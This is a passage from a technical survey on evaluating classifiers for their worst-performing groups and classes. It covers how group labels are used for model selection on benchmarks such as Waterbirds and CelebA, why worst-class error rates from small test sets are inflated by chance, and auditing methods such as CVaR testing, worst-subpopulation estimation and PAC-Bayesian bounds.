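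| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR over examples | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

When tuned without group labels, all three methods did worse than average-loss training tuned with them, which reached 72.6 and 47.2 per cent. The DORO results also depend on tuning with group labels. DORO's developers also tried selecting the model with the lowest CVaR on the validation data, but the results were unsatisfactory. Calculating CVaR from error rates would not help, since by Hu and colleagues' theorem this is the same as selecting for average accuracy.

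GEORGE and adversarial reweighting can work without any group labels, even for tuning. Lahoti and colleagues tuned adversarial reweighting for overall AUC, and Sohoni and colleagues selected the GEORGE model with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster. However, selecting with the true subclass labels raised GEORGE's worst-subclass accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.2 to 83.8 per cent.

Recent evaluations still differ in how they treat the use of group labels for model selection. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's final model by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) separates methods that use group labels for validation, such as Just Train Twice, from those that use none, such as GEORGE. Small differences between published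 scores may therefore reflect how researchers selected the models.

CVaR over examples has had mixed results in newer comparisons. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), it reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.1 per cent on Waterbirds, compared with 64.9 for average-loss training, but its results varied by about seven points between runs. On the earlier SubpopBench, it did slightly worse than average-loss training.

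Some newer methods come close to group DRO. *SAGE* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 88.7 per cent for DISC, which uses no group labels in training or validation, and 89.9 per cent for group DRO. But researchers have known the groups in Waterbirds since 2019, and this may have influenced the design of newer methods, so a dataset with undisclosed groups would be a better test.

A small labelled sample may be enough for tuning. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice kept its worst-group accuracy with 119 validation images, but that accuracy fell to 76.0 per cent with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough. Some methods also train on the labelled sample. MAPLE uses it to learn weights for the training examples. According to *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), MAPLE reached 91.7 per cent on Waterbirds, about the same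 as group DRO, but only 64.1 per cent on CivilComments, compared with 70.0 for group DRO.

A developer who cannot label the training data could therefore ask a few hundred volunteers for their race or sex. But the answers only help the developer select a model that works for the groups on the questionnaire, as they appear in the sample. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group in CelebA between training and testing. The worst-group accuracy of one method, which had been among the best on the original data, fell by about 35 per cent.

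## Measuring the worst group or class from limited data

The worst score among many groups or classes is partly due to bad luck, because the group that comes last is often one whose test examples happened to be difficult. With few examples per group, this selection effect can be larger than the differences a developer wants to measure. Auditors can widen their confidence intervals, leave out small groups, combine information from related groups, or average over the worst few per cent, but each of these remedies has drawbacks, often for the small groups.

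### How chance makes the worst class look worse

Suppose a test set has 1,000 classes with 20 examples each, and a classifier's true error rate is 0.30 on every class. The number of errors in a class follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of exactly k errors is

(20 choose k) × 0.30^k × 0.70^(20 − k).

Multiplying this by 1,000 gives the expected number of classes with each result.

| Errors out of 20 | Observed error rate | Expected number of classes |
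|---|---|---|
| 13 or more | 0.65 or more | 1.3 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 30.8 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 65.4 |

A given class has 13 or more errors with probability 0.00128. The chance that none of the 1,000 classes has that many is (1 − 0.00128)^1,000, or 0.28, and the chance that none has 14 or more is 0.77. The worst class therefore most often has exactly 13 errors, an observed error rate of 0.65. The worst 5 per cent are typically the 48 classes with ten or more errors and two classes with nine. They average about 10.4 errors, an observed error rate of 0.52.

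With 50 test examples per class, as in ImageNet-LT, the two figures fall to 0.52 and 0.44. With 1,000 per class, they are about 0.35 and 0.33. Having fewer classes also helps, but with only ten classes of 20 examples each, the worst observed error rate still averages 0.46.

A worst-class score therefore depends on the test set as well as the classifier, and scores from datasets of different sizes are not comparable. Even on the same test set, a good classifier and a bad one can get similar scores. Suppose a second classifier has a true error rate of 0.60 on one class and 0.30 on the other 999. Its worst observed error rate is also typically 0.65, and the class with the true error rate of 0.60 has the highest observed error rate, without a tie, in only about a quarter of tests.

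Choosing between models by their worst-group scores adds an opposite bias, making the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a classifier, all with a true accuracy of 80 per cent on the worst group, and measures each on 100 validation examples from that group. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will typically appear to be about 88 per cent accurate. In practice, the versions tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the bias. Testing the chosen model on new data removes this bias, but the worst of many groups will still look too bad.

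### Confidence intervals for many groups

The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate of a class with 13 errors in 20 examples is 0.41 to 0.85, which excludes the true rate of 0.30. The interval is reliable for a class the auditor chose in advance, but here the auditor chose the class because of its high observed error rate.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by the number of groups. With 1,000 classes, each interval is allowed a 0.00005 probability of missing the true value. The interval for the worst class then runs from 0.21 to 0.95, which includes the true value but is too wide to be of much use.

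This correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because their errors rise and fall together. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes an alternative by Cherian and Candès that bounds performance for many subpopulations at once using a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data.

Some methods give unreliable intervals for small groups even before any correction. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, therefore calculates AUC intervals differently for groups of 50 or fewer. The toolbox can analyse many intersections, and it displays those that rank highest on a combination of statistical significance and gap size. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but the displayed gaps will tend to be exaggerated for the same reason as the worst class's error rate, and an auditor can check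 them on new data.

### Minimum group sizes and who they exclude

Auditors often leave out groups below a minimum size, and *meval* lets the user set that minimum. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) reports that some combinations of race and gender in the Adult census data contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one. It also warns that dropping such groups can further marginalise already marginalised people. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) gives the example of non-Hispanic American Indian and Alaska Native respondents, who often make up less than 1 per cent of a sample. In a sample of 2,000, that is fewer than 20 people, so a minimum of 30 would exclude them.

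In long-tailed data, requiring a minimum number of test examples per class can exclude most of the classes. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) decided before their experiments to report individual results only for classes with at least about 30 test examples. In their test data, 83 per cent of the classes in Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs, and 97 per cent of those in iNaturalist 2018 had fewer.

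Even with a minimum group size of 30, the remaining estimates can be imprecise. If the true error rate is 0.30, the 95 per cent interval for a group of 30 extends about 0.16 in each direction. An auditor who uses a minimum should at least list the excluded groups and their sizes, so that readers don't mistake missing data for good performance.

### Borrowing strength from related groups

An auditor who only wants to know how much groups differ overall doesn't need a precise estimate for each one. On average, the variance of the observed error rates is the variance of the true rates plus the sampling variance. In the example with 1,000 classes, the sampling variance is 0.30 × 0.70 / 20 = 0.0105, so the observed rates have a standard deviation of about 0.10 even though the true rates are identical. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance from the observed variance leaves roughly zero.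 *De-biasing "bias" measurement* develops a corrected estimator of the disparities between groups and shows that an auditor who uses a bootstrap must also correct for the variability that the bootstrap adds.

The same variances can improve the estimate for each class:

estimate = overall error + w × (observed error − overall error),

where w is the true variance divided by the sum of the true and sampling variances. If the true error rates had a standard deviation of 0.10, w would be 0.49 with 20 examples per class. A class with an observed error rate of 0.65 would then have an estimate of 0.47. If the true rates don't differ at all, w is zero and every class gets the overall rate of 0.30.

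Each demographic group is a combination of attributes that other groups share, so a regression can estimate the error rate for older Black women partly from the results for other women, other Black people and other older people. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a model that adds one effect per attribute to a baseline requires estimating 11 numbers instead of 1,024 separate error rates. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that such methods give reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations, and provides confidence intervals for those estimates.

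A simple regression can hide the gap an auditor is looking for. In the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering, neither race nor sex has an effect on its own, so a model that adds the two effects predicts an error rate of 0.20 for all four groups, although each group's true rate is either 0.05 or 0.35. A goodness-of-fit test, which the structured regression paper also uses, can reveal that such a model is too simple, but it may miss the problem when there are only a few people at each intersection.

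### Averaging over the worst classes

Reporting CVaR instead of the single worst result reduces the noise. If the 1,000-class test were repeated with new examples, the worst observed error rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.04, compared with 0.01 for CVaR, the average over the worst 5 per cent of classes. The CVaR estimate is still biased upward, averaging 0.52 when the true value is 0.30.

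It can also show whether an improvement extends beyond one class. Octadion and colleagues studied conformal prediction, which uses a threshold to choose sets of possible labels. As in the earlier tests of CLIP, these sets had a target of 90 per cent coverage overall. An auditor could raise coverage for the worst classes by calibrating a separate threshold for each class, but rare classes may have no examples left for calibration after training. Octadion and colleagues instead use the weights in the classifier's final layer to predict how much to adjust each class's threshold.

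They removed the calibration examples of 300 ImageNet classes and compared the adjusted thresholds with a single shared one at the same average set size. The table shows coverage for one random split of the data. The last column uses the test labels to set the thresholds, so it shows roughly how much improvement was possible.

| Measure | Shared threshold | Predicted adjustment | Adjustment using test labels |
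|---|---|---|---|
| Worst class | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.792 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.731 | 0.738 | 0.823 |
| Average over all 300 classes | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.881 |

The worst class improved by 0.033, but the average of the worst 15 classes improved by only 0.007. With about 76 test images per class, a gain of 0.033 amounts to fewer than three images, and a different class was worst after the adjustment. Over five splits, the average gain for the worst class was 0.058, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.006 to 0.110.

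Chance alone doesn't explain the worst class's low coverage. If all 300 classes had a true coverage of 0.904, the lowest observed value would typically be about 0.80, well above the observed 0.658. Octadion and colleagues chose the strength of their adjustment to maximise worst-class coverage, which may be why the gain was so concentrated. They suggest choosing the strength by CVaR in future work.

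They also limited the number of ImageNet test images per class, and below about 35 images they could no longer demonstrate an improvement, even with thresholds based on the test labels. The median class has three held-out examples in Pl@ntNet-300K and two in iNaturalist. On Pl@ntNet-300K, their method seemed to have no effect until they restricted the evaluation to the 98 classes, out of 1,081, with at least 75 test images. On those classes, the gain was 0.019, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.028. A published finding that a method does not help the rarest classes may therefore reflect a lack of test images.

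### Testing for gaps across many groups

An auditor who only wants to know whether any substantial gap exists may need less data than one who measures every group. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* considers a rate, such as the share of people who receive a positive decision, and defines a group's gap as the distance between its rate and the average over groups. The test must distinguish the case where every gap is zero from the case where a summary of the gaps is at least ε.

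If the summary is the largest gap and the groups are equally common, any test based on randomly sampled people needs a number of examples proportional to the number of groups divided by ε². The paper replaces the largest gap with the CVaR of the gaps. The test then relies on the variance of the groups' rates. If groups with a total weight of α have an average gap of at least ε, they alone contribute at least αε² to the variance. The procedure is as follows:

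1. Sample people and keep track of their groups.
2. In groups with at least two sampled people, count how often both members of a pair have the outcome. This estimates the square of the group's rate.
3. Combine these estimates into an estimate of the variance between groups.
4. Report a gap if the result is at least αε²/2.

For fixed α and ε, the number of people needed to test CVaR grows with the square root of the number of groups, and no group needs enough examples for a precise estimate. Going from 10 to 20 yes-or-no attributes multiplies the number of groups by 1,024. The data needed to test the largest gap grows by the same factor, while the data needed to test CVaR grows by a factor of only 32. The paper proves that when groups have equal weights, no test of CVaR on randomly sampled people can improve on this square-root growth.

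In a different sampling scheme, the auditor first picks groups at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and then samples two people from each chosen group. If no single group has a large weight, the number of people needed is on the order of 1/(α²ε⁴), however many groups there are. In a simulation with 1,024 equally common groups, this scheme was almost always right with 100 samples. But the auditor must be able to find two members of any group, which may be expensive if a group contains one person in 100,000.

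The simulation also favoured CVaR, because a fifth of the groups had a rate of 0.05 and the rest had 0.50. If only one of the 1,024 groups had the low rate, CVaR at α = 0.1 would be about 0.005, and the test would be very unlikely to detect the gap. The paper acknowledges that CVaR can miss gaps that affect only very rare groups.

The paper also calculates how many attributes an auditor could handle with 50,000 samples and a threshold of ε = 0.1. For the largest gap, testing becomes little better than random guessing at 18 yes-or-no attributes. For CVaR with α = 0.1, the paper gives a limit of 25, but this comes from an impossibility bound, so it doesn't show that a test with 25 attributes would work. The paper's guarantee for its own test suggests it would need millions of samples, before constant factors.

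### Auditing the worst subpopulation of a given size

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives a method that doesn't need a list of groups. The auditor chooses a set of attributes, which can include continuous ones such as age, and a minimum share α of the data. The method then estimates the highest average loss in any subpopulation that those attributes can define and that meets the minimum share. This loss equals the CVaR of the expected loss given the attributes.

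The difficulty is that an auditor sees one person's loss, not the expected loss of people with the same attributes. Li and colleagues estimate it in stages:

1. Divide the test data into several parts. Set one part aside, and use the others to train a model that predicts the classifier's loss from the attributes.
2. Apply this model to the part set aside, and calculate the average predicted loss of the worst-off share α.
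3. Add the average difference between actual and predicted loss for the people whom the model places in that tail.
4. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

The correction in the third step largely removes the selection effect because, in effect, one part of the data picks out the tail and another measures its loss. With 1,000 classes that all have an error rate of 0.30, the estimate would be about 0.30 instead of 0.52. The method can still underestimate the worst subpopulation's loss, because a poor model of the losses will pick the wrong people. Li and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals are valid for large samples if the model's predictions improve fast enough as the data grow.

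An auditor can also set the highest acceptable average loss and find the smallest α for which the worst subpopulation's loss stays below it. If that α is small, even small subpopulations have an acceptable average loss.

One case study audited regression models that predicted the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients from demographic, genetic and clinical data. At a subpopulation size of α = 0.05, the worst subpopulation's loss was up to six times the average. Linear regression did about as well as three other methods at every subpopulation size, so the audit gave no reason to prefer a more complicated model.

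In a second case study, they compared four networks that classify land use in satellite images. They ran the audit on images taken up to 2013 and then checked the networks on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Network | Accuracy to 2013 (%) | Loss to 2013 | Accuracy 2016–18 (%) | Loss 2016–18 | Loss in Africa 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on CLIP | 61 | 2.78 | 56 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet | 61 | 2.78 | 53 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
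| DenseNet with a robustness penalty | 59 | 2.44 | 51 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61 | 2.75 | 53 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

The DenseNet with a robustness penalty had the lowest average loss on the older images. In the audit, however, the CLIP-based network did best, by a margin that grew as α fell. It also did best on the later images, especially in Africa. But this is a single comparison of four networks, and Li and colleagues included CLIP because earlier work had found it robust.

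### Guarantees from PAC-Bayesian bounds

PAC-Bayesian bounds limit how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. They treat training as moving from an initial probability distribution over models to a final one, and the guarantee weakens as the two distributions differ more. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* extends these bounds to a version of CVaR over groups that also limits how far the group weights as a whole may diverge from reference weights, such as each group's share of the data. If this extra limit is loose enough, the measure is ordinary CVaR.

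With k groups, nᵢ examples and reference weight pᵢ for group i, and losses between 0 and 1, the true CVaR is at most the measured CVaR plus

√[p₁ × (D + ln(2k√n₁/δ)) / (2αn₁) + … + pₖ × (D + ln(2k√nₖ/δ)) / (2αnₖ)],

where D measures how far training moved the distribution and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds for CVaR treated each example as its own group. The new result also covers a single model drawn from the final distribution, which is closer to what developers deploy. The bound also limits the loss of every class with a reference weight of α or more, since CVaR is never below it.

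The allowance depends heavily on the reference weights. If they are the groups' shares, pᵢ/nᵢ is the same for every group, and a small group adds no more to the allowance than a large one. For 1,000 examples, 960 in one class and 40 in the other, with α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and D = 0, the allowance is 0.26 with share weights and 0.64 with equal weights. For 1,000 classes with 20 examples each and α = 0.05, it is about 2.5, which is too large to be useful for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

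The paper tested the bounds with classes as the groups on four small imbalanced datasets, including one for detecting oil spills, where the rare class makes up 4 per cent of the examples. It reports the bounds only in plots. They became looser as α fell, but at α = 0.3 and below, the class-based bound was the tightest of the three compared. It also produced the models with the best F-scores. But the α with the tightest bound did not give the best F-score, so a developer can't choose α by minimising the bound.

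The experiments used half of the training data to learn the initial distribution and the other half to minimise the bound. The second stage used a learning rate of only 10⁻⁸, so it can barely have changed the network. The bound therefore worked much like an ordinary test on held-out data, and likewise required enough examples.
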